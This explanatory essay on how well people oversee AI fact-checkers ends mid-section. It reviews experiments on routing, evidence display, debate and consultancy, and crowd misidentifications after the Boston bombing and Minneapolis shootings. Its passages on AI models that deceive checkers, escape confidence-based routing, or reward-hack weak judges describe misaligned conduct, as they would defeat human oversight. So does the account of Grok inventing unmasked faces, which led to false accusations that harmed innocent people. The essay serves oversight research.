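Better AI leaves people less to contribute. Agarwal and colleagues used their 2024 measurements of people to predict the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading mid-2026 model that could search the web. Sol alone matched the labels on 86.4% of statements. Routing would still send people about 14% of the statements but raise accuracy by only 0.4 points. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83%. These predictions assume that people would respond to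 Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, and they leave out what people might gain from reading the sources Sol found.

### Passages and explanations

Two other studies support showing passages from the source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked people to check details that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group received the whole article, another received the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the AI's answer, and a third received an AI-written explanation.

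People with the three paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as those with the whole article, and faster. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them accepted more answers and missed more errors. The researchers had told the AI to justify the answer it was given, so it mostly argued for that answer. A more neutral explanation might do less harm. When an answer is wrong, choosing paragraphs by a search based on its wording can miss the one that refutes it. Irons and colleagues suggest that showing the whole article may be safer for complex answers.

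In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) let 208 people open two evidence documents beside an AI's verdict on a claim. Participants named the evidence as their most useful source of information in every version of the experiment, whether or not the AI was right. They used it less when they also had a plain-language explanation. Every participant saw the verdict, so the experiment can't show what would happen without one.

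The wording of an interface's question may affect whether people check the claim or only rate the assistant. In the pilot, the researchers first asked people whether a claim was true, and people often read the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. An investigator might want that behavior, but the researchers wanted to study reactions to the AI. They changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and set a five-minute limit.

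The evidence should also be on the same screen as the AI's answer, because a link helps only the checkers who follow it. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, participants clicked on the sources beneath an AI's answer only 22% to 28% of the time.

### When the assistant is unsure

People may misread what an assistant says when it can't settle a claim. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw ChatGPT 3.5's assessment of each headline. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called only three true and four false, and was unsure about 13.

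The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. ChatGPT's opinions did not improve discernment. People's belief in true headlines it had called false fell by about 13 points, and their belief in false headlines it was unsure about rose by about 9 points. When unsure, ChatGPT often began by calling the claim possible, and some readers may have taken that as mild support.

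The 9-point rise is based on only two headlines, and the model is now very old. Still, the result complicates the advice that a system should answer "unverified" when in doubt. It would probably be safer for the assistant to list what it searched for and what evidence is missing than to call a claim "possible".

Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points, but this doesn't show that readers trust people more than AI. The human fact-checks always gave the right verdict and also stated whether the publisher was trustworthy, while ChatGPT was often wrong or undecided. DeVerna and colleagues also collected the responses to the human fact-checks a year after the others.

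### Mistakes that people never see

Routing sends people the verdicts the AI is unsure about, but the AI also makes mistakes when it is confident. In the DeepMind experiment, the AI's verdict differed from the reference label on about 236 sentences. People judged 280 sentences, which included 111 of these, and never saw the other 1,638, which included 125. Even perfect checkers could therefore have raised overall agreement with the labels only to 93.5%.

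Some of the 125 may not be mistakes, because the people who made the reference labels also err. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 cases in which Sol disagreed with their reference labels and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If the same proportion held for all its apparent errors, Sol's real accuracy would be closer to 95% than 86%. Twenty cases are too few for a precise correction, but they show how hard it is becoming to tell whether help makes checkers more accurate or only brings their answers closer to imperfect labels.

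Routing also needs a confidence score that is lower when the AI is wrong. Xu and colleagues tested this on questions that required specialist knowledge, web search, careful reading of long texts or spotting deception. GPT-5-mini alone answered 68.9% correctly and routing raised this to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to confirm the difference. On the three sets of deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. People were about as good as the model on one of these sets and seemed to notice different warning signs, so they might have helped if the score had identified the right questions to send them.

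When the model split each question into subtasks and gave people the ones it was unsure about, people did better on some reading and search questions, but their accuracy on the deception questions did not improve. For a conversation in which an AI might be acting suspiciously, the model made subtasks about the topic, such as gardening advice, and none were about whether the AI was being deceptive.

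None of these experiments tested an assistant that tries to mislead its checker. Removing the verdict would be a poor defence against such an assistant, because it could still quote selectively. It might also escape routing, because the DeepMind team measured confidence by how often the AI agreed with itself, and a system that gave the same false verdict in all 50 runs would score 1.0. The experiments also used short, separate claims, so they can't show whether evidence helps people notice when a series of true sentences, like those about the Minab missile, adds up to a false story.

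One inexpensive precaution is to have trained fact-checkers review a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts without seeing its report. At the DeepMind error rate, 100 such verdicts would contain about eight mistakes. Checking them wouldn't find most of the 125 mistakes, but it would give an estimate of their number that doesn't depend on the AI's confidence.

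## Testing rival explanations and resisting confirmation bias

People who already think a claim is probably true tend to notice what fits it and explain away what doesn't, a tendency known as confirmation bias. Checkers are especially prone to it when the claim comes from an AI that is usually right, because they can reasonably expect it to be right again. Investigators and intelligence analysts try to guard against this bias by writing down rival explanations and looking for evidence that would fit one but not the others.

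### A matrix for the Minab strike

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, turned this habit into a procedure called the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the plausible explanations and the relevant evidence, then marks in a matrix whether each piece of evidence fits or conflicts with each explanation. The analyst sets aside evidence that fits every explanation equally well and picks the explanation with the least evidence against it, since a false explanation can still fit a great deal of evidence. Finally, the analyst checks how much the conclusion depends on doubtful evidence and notes what future findings would change it.

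The evidence from Minab would fill a small matrix like this:

| Evidence | A US missile hit the school | A failed Iranian rocket did all the damage | US missiles hit the compound, but a failed Iranian rocket hit the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| The school is in ruins | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The photo of the supposed rocket launch came from Zanjan | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Several nearby buildings are damaged | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
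| A video shows a Tomahawk landing beside the school | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
| Iranian officials photographed Tomahawk fragments | Fits | Conflicts weakly | Fits |
| Conflicts | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The top two rows, the ruins and the debunked photo, don't help to choose between the explanations, although people often argue about such evidence online. Someone might have posted a false photo no matter what hit the school. The last two rows overlap, because a Tomahawk landing nearby would leave fragments to photograph. Counting both rows in full would repeat the mistake of treating copies as corroboration.

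The third column shows a weakness in Heuer's rule. The third explanation conflicts with nothing in the table, so it ties with the first. But it requires an Iranian rocket to have failed and fallen on a school next to a compound that the United States was attacking that day. An analyst would rightly think this coincidence unlikely, but the matrix has nowhere to record that judgment. The matrix does show what to look for next, since fragments with a documented location inside the school would help to separate the first and third explanations. The US military's reported preliminary finding that a US strike was likely also counts against the third, and the military had no obvious motive to invent it.

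### Controlled tests of the technique

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the technique on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. A random half learned it in a half-day training session. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They had 12 pieces of evidence, such as the language he spoke, and knew how common each was in each tribe.

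The tribes made up 5% (Acanda), 20% (Bango), 30% (Conda) and 45% (Dengo) of the population. Combining these shares with the evidence gives a 46% chance that the man was a Conda, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda. Dividing each chance by the tribe's share of the population shows how much the evidence raised or lowered it. The ratio is about 1.5 for Conda (46 ÷ 30), 1.6 for Acanda (8 ÷ 5) and 0.7 for the other two. The evidence therefore can't separate Conda from Acanda, and Conda is more likely only because its base rate is six times as high.

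| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how informative each piece of evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

(Some untrained analysts wrote too little to be included in the last two rows.)

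Training made the analysts more thorough in some ways but no more accurate. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed Heuer's central rule of counting just the conflicting evidence. Most also counted supporting evidence, which Dhami and colleagues consider the better method because it uses all the information. In a second analysis of the experiment, *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities the analysts gave for each tribe. The trained group's probabilities were less coherent (for example, in whether they added up to 100%) and marginally less accurate.

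With groups this small, the technique could have raised or lowered the success rate by 20 points without the experiment detecting it. The task also supplied all four explanations, so it couldn't show whether the technique helps people think of explanations they would have missed, which may be its most useful effect for an investigator. Dhami and colleagues argue that a technique that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That argument is persuasive for weighing evidence but less so for thinking of explanations. The earlier tests also used numerical evidence assumed to be perfectly accurate, a limit Karvetski and Mandel (2023) point out in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, and investigators rarely have such evidence.

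Older studies had mixed results. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, a small study of 24 participants by the US research organisation MITRE, found that people's existing beliefs strongly affected how they assessed new evidence. According to Dhami and colleagues' review, the technique reduced this bias among participants with no analysis experience, but not among experienced ones, who were less biased to begin with. In another small study, nine groups of three students used the technique and all still showed the bias, most strongly when group members had similar beliefs.

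Dhami and colleagues see more promise in asking people to "consider the opposite". In a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston, people dismissed less of the evidence against their views after imagining how they would have reacted if it had pointed the other way. An AI can do part of this for a checker by producing an argument for each possible answer.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

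Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried this in the first of two studies in *Confirmation bias*. They asked 192 people four questions each, with two possible answers per question, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. After a first guess, participants could question GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. The model had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants first read an argument for each answer.

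Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% of the time afterwards. They would have done better still by accepting the model's original answers, which were 75% correct.

The 192 participants answered 768 questions in total. The model was right on 576 of them, and the participants were right on about 545. Participants corrected 72 of the model's wrong answers but got about 103 questions wrong that the model had got right.

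Not all 72 rescues came from good questioning. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer and argued for it. In another 40, participants noticed the model's contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. This takes skill and resembles how an investigator treats an unreliable witness. But Recchia and colleagues warn that this approach would probably fail against a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another, or one that deceives the checker competently.

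Final accuracy was 73% for people who had read both arguments and 69% for those who hadn't, but the researchers' planned test found no significant gain from the arguments. The arguments did make people more cautious. On average, talking with the model multiplied the odds that people gave its original answer by about five if they hadn't read the arguments and by about three if they had. On questions the model had got wrong, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. The arguments also moved the probabilities people gave further from the truth on average, because doubting the model was usually a mistake.

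The two-sided reports in the DeepMind study didn't raise accuracy either. Both results suggest that showing people a case for each answer lowers their trust in the AI but doesn't help them much in judging when to distrust it.

### Twenty minutes of online research

One objection to the first study is that people could check the model only against itself. In the second, Recchia and colleagues let people search the web. They recruited 106 British freelancers who had done well on a short version of the task and gave each of them 48 questions on the same kinds of subject over several weeks. Participants gave a first estimate, then read an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning. The researchers told them only that the AI was usually right but sometimes wrong; 75% of its answers were correct. Participants then researched each question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and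 recorded their screens.

Half of them also received research guidance, about six questions that GPT-4 suggested investigating. The guided group was right 73% of the time and the unguided group 74%, a difference that could be chance. If everyone took the full 20 minutes, the participants did about 1,700 hours of research. They were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer.

They also became more confident in the AI's answers after the research, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less when the AI was wrong, so the research helped them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones, but not enough to make them less confident in the wrong ones.

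An example in the paper suggests how this can happen. Participants had to choose a Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options were identical except that one used *klaku* and the other *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku*, explaining that *krixa* means "scream". Looking up those two words would settle the question. But the guidance also suggested checking the translation of "At the funeral, I", which was the same in both options. A participant who looked it up would confirm something GPT-4 had written but be no closer to knowing which option was right, because in Heuer's matrix this evidence would be consistent with both hypotheses.

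Confirming a few statements in an AI answer can make a checker too confident in the whole answer. Suppose a correct answer contains ten true statements, while a wrong one contains nine true statements and one false. A checker who tests three at random will find all three true every time if the answer is correct, and 70% of the time if it is wrong. Three successful checks should therefore multiply the odds that the answer is correct by only 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. A checker who started out 75% sure should end up 81% sure, but one who felt that each success doubled the odds would end up 96% sure.

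Recchia and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that people may have grown more confident whenever they found support for *any* of the AI's claims. They didn't test this directly, and some of their evidence may count against it. Ten other people who researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answers were also right 73% of the time. If seeing the answers had badly biased people, those who never saw them might have done better. But two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study. A group of ten is too small to show whether seeing the answers biased people.

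The results from those ten people suggest that research is more useful when checkers do it before seeing the AI's answer. If the checkers are right 73% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 62% of the questions, and 89% of those shared answers will be correct. When they disagree, the AI will be right only about 53% of the time, so those questions should go to an expert. In practice, hard questions would fool both, which would make the shared answers less reliable. Still, research done after reading the AI's answer can't provide this second opinion, because the answer has already influenced it.

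Paying participants for correct answers may have made the guidance less harmful. In the first wave, the guided group was right significantly less often than the unguided group (72% versus 74%). In the second, Recchia and colleagues paid $15 for each correct answer and changed the instructions, and the difference disappeared. But participants still became more confident in the AI's wrong answers. The guidance was mediocre, since experts thought only about 40% of its questions were likely to help a non-expert.

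The models in these studies date from 2023, so the 75% is weak evidence about current systems. A better model would presumably write better research questions, but its mistakes would also be harder to catch. If it were right 95% of the time, a checker would have to overrule it very selectively to improve on it. The findings about checkers' habits are less likely to be out of date. Letting people search freely is not enough to make them good overseers, even when they have plenty of time and a reason to be careful.

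### Debate in front of people

In debate, AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model judges which is right. Supporters hope that keeping up a lie is harder than exposing one. An experimenter can compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They selected 68 judges from 650 candidates, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical. The judges assessed claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Each judge gave a verdict before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, in which they could ask questions. In debate, one copy of the model argued that the claim was true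 and another that it was false. In consultancy, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and both kinds used reference sources.

| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

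Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was large among mainstream judges but could be due to chance among sceptical ones. Much of the benefit for mainstream judges came from keeping their correct answers. They switched from right to wrong in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies. A second AI that contradicts a persuasive falsehood therefore helps protect a checker whose first opinion is sound.

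*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The topics were scientific developments that most people know little about, such as "mirror life". The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic. Each person then judged a single case, argued by Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy, in which the model argued for one assigned side, left accuracy about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

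This is weaker evidence for debate than the 16-point rise suggests. After debate, 53 of 92 people answered correctly, compared with 39 of 80 after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. The debate group also began below 50%. People who merely guessed again would have moved up towards 50%, so some of the improvement might have happened without any argument. The consultancy group began at about 50%, so guessing again would not be expected to raise its score.

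Combining judges' votes worked better than relying on one judge. When Carro and colleagues weighted the votes of people who had seen a debate by their confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the case after the debate didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

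### Debate in front of weaker models

People can't judge every answer a model gives during training, so developers also want to know whether a weaker AI can judge them instead. Carro and colleagues found that the answer depended on the model. When the models weren't told to hold a belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers told models to hold a general belief, true or false, debate significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's title is therefore a little too sweeping. Some of these models also had little left to correct, probably because they had seen the facts in training. Rahman and colleagues had earlier got a better result by having AI judges play people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. Those judges reached 78.5% after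 debate.

When Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Panels of different models did better, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58% to 64%. This is some evidence for open-source investigators' view that agreement is worth more when it comes from independent sources. However, the models in the mixed panels also played different characters, so the gain may not be due to the mix of models alone.

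Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They gave stronger models programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and asked weaker models to judge whether the answers were correct. In their version of debate, a critic reads the answer and can either agree or disagree with it. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the model defends the answer it chooses. Debate raised the judges' macro-F1 scores by 0.07 to 0.16 in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

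Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objection instead of accepting it on trust. In the three successful pairings, judges had checked the answer themselves in at least 91% of the debates where they reached a correct verdict. For gpt-oss-20B, one of the unsuccessful judges, the figure was 31%, down from 82% with no critic, because it relied on the critic instead of checking. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers could test both conditions before they rely on a critic.

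Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of rebuttal changed hardly any verdicts. For a judge with limited time, an answer, one independent objection and a check of that objection may therefore be enough, at least when the objection is concrete, such as an input that makes the program fail.

Training a model on better verdicts may not improve it, because the model may learn to exploit the judge's remaining mistakes, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate during training on mathematics problems with known answers. One model played both the solver and the critic, and a weaker model judged. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that it won, and the critic received the rest. Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising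 while its answers got worse. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then stayed near that level. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the known answers.

In early trials without a word limit, the critic cheated too, writing longer and longer critiques and winning almost every time because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but also kept the critic from explaining some objections properly. An extra round of rebuttal helped when the researchers made the judge even weaker, so rebuttals may be more useful in training than Elasky and colleagues found them in judging.

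### What a method has to beat

Rahman and Carro found that debate worked better than consultancy in which the consultant argued for a randomly assigned side. Recchia and colleagues, whose participants saw the answer the AI preferred, found no overall gain from their methods. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the methods were compared with different baselines.

Rahman's data can show how much this matters. Judges who heard a single consultant were right in about 84% of the sessions in which the consultant argued for the truth, and in about 37% of the others. Their accuracy therefore depends heavily on how often the consultant is right. If people reacted to every consultant in the same way, the results would be:

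| How often the AI is right | People who hear only that AI | Accepting the AI's answer | People who watch a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 90% | 70% |

Debate ranks first by a wide margin in the first row, which is close to the actual experiment. It ranks last in the last row, even though the debate itself is unchanged. The lower rows are only rough guides, because people would probably trust a consultant more if they knew it was right 90% of the time, and stronger debaters might help them more. But without the first column, a developer can learn very little from a headline that debate beats consultancy by ten points.

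Another common baseline is direct answering, in which the judge decides without help. Comparing a method with this baseline shows how much the method adds to what the judge already knew. In Rahman's experiment, debate added seven points. An experimenter can also ask an AI directly, which gave more correct answers on Carro's questions than having people judge a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time before seeing any debate, while people who had watched the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself were right 58% of the time.

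Accepting a model's answer isn't oversight, however, because it works only if the model is honest and usually right, which is what the checker is supposed to find out. Random-side consultancy is better for testing a different danger, an AI that argues as skilfully for falsehoods as for the truth. Open consultancy is closer to ordinary use, though most of the AI's errors there are still honest. The researcher Fabien Roger has proposed a stricter version of open consultancy that trains the AI to be as convincing as possible about whichever answer it chooses.

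Baselines also affect how earlier successes look. Elasky and colleagues note that debate did well in experiments that hid a text from the judge, because the debaters could quote from it, and that the advantage shrank when the judge could read it too. A checker who can open the source is in the same position as a judge who can read the text. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the encouraging first trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a model did better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded by answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy will work less well as models come to know nearly everything their checkers know.

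Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model. The DeepMind fact-checking trial was close to such a test. In the full report, the AI argued for its own verdict, as in open consultancy, and raters did better on the doubtful sentences when they saw only the evidence.

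## How online groups named the wrong people, and what organised groups do differently

Most of the checkers in these experiments worked alone or in small groups, on questions whose answers the researchers knew. After a bombing or a shooting, thousands of strangers may work on the same question before anyone knows the answer. A crowd can find more evidence than one person, but its members can also repeat a single mistake until they seem to agree on it. In Boston in 2013 and in Minneapolis in 2026, crowds accused people who had nothing to do with the crime.

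### Boston, April 2013

On 15 April 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured 264. Users of the discussion sites Reddit and 4chan began searching photos of the race for people with heavy backpacks. Online sleuths cast suspicion on at least four innocent people that week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boston bombings*. The New York Post put a photo of two men at the race on its front page under the headline "Bag Men", though neither was a suspect.

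On the afternoon of 18 April the FBI released photos of two suspects and asked the public for help. Hern (2013) points out in *When crowdsourcing goes wrong* that neither man had come up in Reddit's searches. That evening a former classmate of Sunil Tripathi tweeted that the second suspect looked like him. Tripathi was a 22-year-old student at Brown University who had been missing since 16 March, and his family had been publicising his photo to help find him. A Reddit user linked to reports of his disappearance and asked whether he was the bomber. Others made an animation to show how alike the two faces were.

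The resemblance was a weak lead because the FBI's photos were grainy and many young men would have looked something like the suspects in them. Tripathi's disappearance made people notice him but did not connect him to Boston. Hern writes that Reddit's users could not tell a needle from "a needle-like piece of hay". He thinks it was reasonable to show the photos to as many people as possible, as a wanted poster does. The mistake was to discuss the resulting names in public instead of sending them to the FBI. Arizona Public Radio (2013) reported that shortly after 10 pm, Tripathi's family took down the Facebook page they had made for him because hateful posts were arriving.

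While police chased the real suspects that night, people listening to police scanners posted what they heard on Reddit and Twitter. At 2:42 am a Twitter user who had been following the Tripathi rumour praised everyone for passing the internet's test of "be right, not first". According to International Business Times' *The Sunil Tripathi Saga Is Not A Lesson About Police Scanners*, the same user posted a minute later that the Boston police had identified the suspects as Mike Mulugeta and Sunil Tripathi. At 2:50 another user posted the same two names and attributed them to the police scanner, which the 2:43 tweet had not mentioned.

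The police had named neither man as a suspect. An officer had spelled out a surname on the radio as "M as in Mike, Mulugeta" in an unrelated matter, according to CJR's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015), and nobody had mentioned Tripathi. The Brown Daily Herald's *The dangers of new vigilantism* (2013) reports that many Reddit commenters called the supposed scanner mention the damning evidence they needed. They took it for a second source that confirmed the resemblance. Since the person who first tweeted the names already knew the rumour, the supposed confirmation may well have come from the rumour itself.

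Journalists then gave the claim more weight. Reporters from the Associated Press, CNN, Bloomberg and Reuters phoned the family, and Tripathi's sister missed 58 calls in little more than an hour. In one voicemail, a reporter from the news site Talking Points Memo stated as fact that the scanner had identified her brother as a potential suspect. That could have been checked against a recording of the police radio, but not by asking the family. In an article published the same day, Hern wrote that the name had turned up on the scanner and blamed the police for the mistake.

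The FBI named the real suspects, the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, shortly before 7 am. Tripathi had died weeks before the bombing, but his death only became known on 23 April.

Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014), in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, measured how the rumour spread on Twitter. They collected tweets about the bombing and sorted those that mentioned Tripathi's first or last name into misinformation, corrections and other. Until 2 am, people linked him to the bombing in one to three tweets a minute, mostly as speculation. Between 2:40 and 3:00, the rate jumped from 40 to 4,690 tweets per ten minutes. In the whole collection, 22,819 tweets spread the rumour and 4,485 corrected it, a ratio of about five to one.

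That was a fairly good result for the crowd, since the ratio was 44 to one for a false story about a girl killed while running the race and 18 to one for a claim that government agents had planted the bombs. Corrections about Tripathi had also begun to overtake the rumour before the FBI's announcement. But people kept posting corrections for days as they discussed what had gone wrong, so the overall ratio makes the first hours look better than they were. The data also have gaps, because Twitter limited the collection at busy times and it sometimes failed completely. Tweet counts also don't measure how many people believed the tweets.

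### Minneapolis, January 2026

On 7 January 2026 an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good, aged 37, in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in bystanders' videos. Users of X uploaded frames from a video and asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, to remove the mask. Grok had no information about the hidden part of his face, so it generated that part without evidence. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) describes several versions of the resulting picture, including one in which the man is smiling.

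By that night the picture was circulating with a name, Steve Grove. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) said that the origin of the name was not immediately clear. *False Identification of ICE Shooter as "Steve Grove" Targets Unrelated Individuals* (Hillis, 2026) reported that Renée DiResta, who studies disinformation, thought people had probably run the invented face through a reverse image search, which returned the name. Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* also described people apparently getting false matches from facial recognition. This explanation is likely but not established, and it fits the fact that Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, resembles the invented face.

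Grove woke up the next day to accusations all over his Facebook pages. He had never been to Minnesota and had spent the day of the shooting in his shop or at home. People threatened him and his family, and Meta removed his personal account.

Another Steve Grove is the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. Thousands of posts attacked him, and one called on people to find his address. Others accused his newspaper of hiding the truth and urged a boycott. His accusers probably didn't need a resemblance, because he was well known in Minnesota and shared the name they already had.

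Journalists identified the agent without using the picture. Vice President JD Vance and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had both mentioned that a car dragged the same agent in June 2025. The details Vance gave matched a federal court filing that named the officer as Jonathan Ross, and by 8 January the Star Tribune and several other outlets had published his name. Unlike the supposed scanner mention in Boston, the court filing was an independent source, because it was written before the shooting and so could not have been based on rumours about it.

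Later that month two federal agents killed Alex Pretti in the same city, and people online accused a man who had been at home in Ohio. He gave PolitiFact timestamped video to prove it, but his public X account already contained a good clue, a post about the weather in Ohio from about 40 minutes after the shooting. People also used AI to sharpen blurry footage to compare a weapon in it with an official photo. Bellingcat's Giancarlo Fiorella explained in CP24's *Here’s how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* that the tools produced crisp pictures of a weapon that didn't match the real one.

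After the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, a sheriff's office in Utah posted an AI-made version of a grainy FBI photo. DW's *AI image of Kirk shooter fuels conspiracy* (2025) reports that people compared it with the police photo of the arrested man, saw differences in the ears and mouth, and claimed that the FBI had the wrong man.

People who accuse the wrong person don't always correct themselves. DiResta describes another case in *The Rumor Mill and the Propaganda Machine*. People online blamed a student, but police identified a man who had no connection to the student. Some of the accusers quietly deleted their posts, and others carried on as if nothing had happened.

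### What a match with an invented face is worth

Cooper and Farid (2026) tested whether AI can recover a hidden face well enough to identify someone. They had ChatGPT and Gemini reconstruct the faces of 91 US senators from news photos of them wearing masks, then compared the results with the senators' official portraits. ArcFace, a widely used face recognition system, scored each pair from −1 (no similarity) to 1 (a perfect match). Two ordinary photos of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and photos of different people scored 0.04. The reconstructed faces fell in between, at 0.41 for ChatGPT and 0.37 for Gemini.

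A face recognition system scores how similar two faces are and reports a match if the score is above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off produces more false matches but misses fewer true ones. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system reports as matches.

| False match rate | Two ordinary photos of one person that fail to match | Reconstructed senators who fail to match their portrait |
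|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0000% | 8.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.0001% | 28.6% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0049% | 52.3% |

With a second recognition system, AdaFace, the middle figure in the last column was 23.1% instead of 28.6%. Results also varied when Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask the same senator 100 times, with scores ranging from 0.29 to 0.54. Judging by the averages in the paper, the cut-off for a false match rate of 0.01% is about 0.34, so the senator would match his own portrait on some attempts but not others.

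Cooper and Farid did not test Grok on the senators, because it offered no way to automate the task. On a set of faces with the lower half cut off, Grok did about as well as Gemini and better than ChatGPT. The senators may also have been easier than strangers, since the models' training data probably included pictures of them.

A failure rate of 28.6% may sound tolerable, because it means that 71.4% of the reconstructed faces do match their owner. The larger problem is how many other people match. Suppose someone searches 10 million faces, one of which belongs to the masked man. At a false match rate of 0.01%, about 1,000 strangers will match as well. The probability that any one match is the right man is:

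0.714 ÷ (1,000 + 0.714) ≈ 0.07%

That is a probability of about 1 in 1,400. If the masked man isn't in the database, the search will still return about 1,000 matches, all of them wrong. With the strictest cut-off in the table, only about ten strangers would match and the probability would rise to 4.6%, but the search would miss the right man more than half the time.

Looking only at the best match would not solve this. If strangers' scores follow a normal curve with the average and spread that Cooper and Farid report, the most similar of 10 million strangers would score about 0.46. An ordinary photo of the right man would score well above that, at around 0.71, but a reconstructed face would score only around 0.4, so the best match would usually be a stranger. People who have seen image searches work well on ordinary photos may therefore trust them far too much on reconstructed faces.

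The figure of 1,000 is a rough estimate. Cooper and Farid set their cut-offs by comparing real photos of people of the same sex and race, so a mixed database would give fewer false matches. They did not measure how often an AI-made face matches a stranger. If AI tends to produce average-looking faces, there could be many more false matches.

A match is much more likely to be right when other evidence has already narrowed the search. If duty records showed that the agent was one of 20 people, the expected number of false matches would be 19 × 0.0001, or about 0.002, and a match would be right more than 99% of the time. This again assumes that invented faces match strangers no more often than real photos do. In Boston and Minneapolis, people searched the whole internet first and then looked for reasons to believe what they had found.

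### When many people share one mistake

The number of people who repeat a name can be evidence that it is the right one, under conditions the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If each member of a group is right more often than not, and they make their mistakes independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. The table shows what happens to the majority vote when members are each right 70% of the time but their mistakes are not independent.

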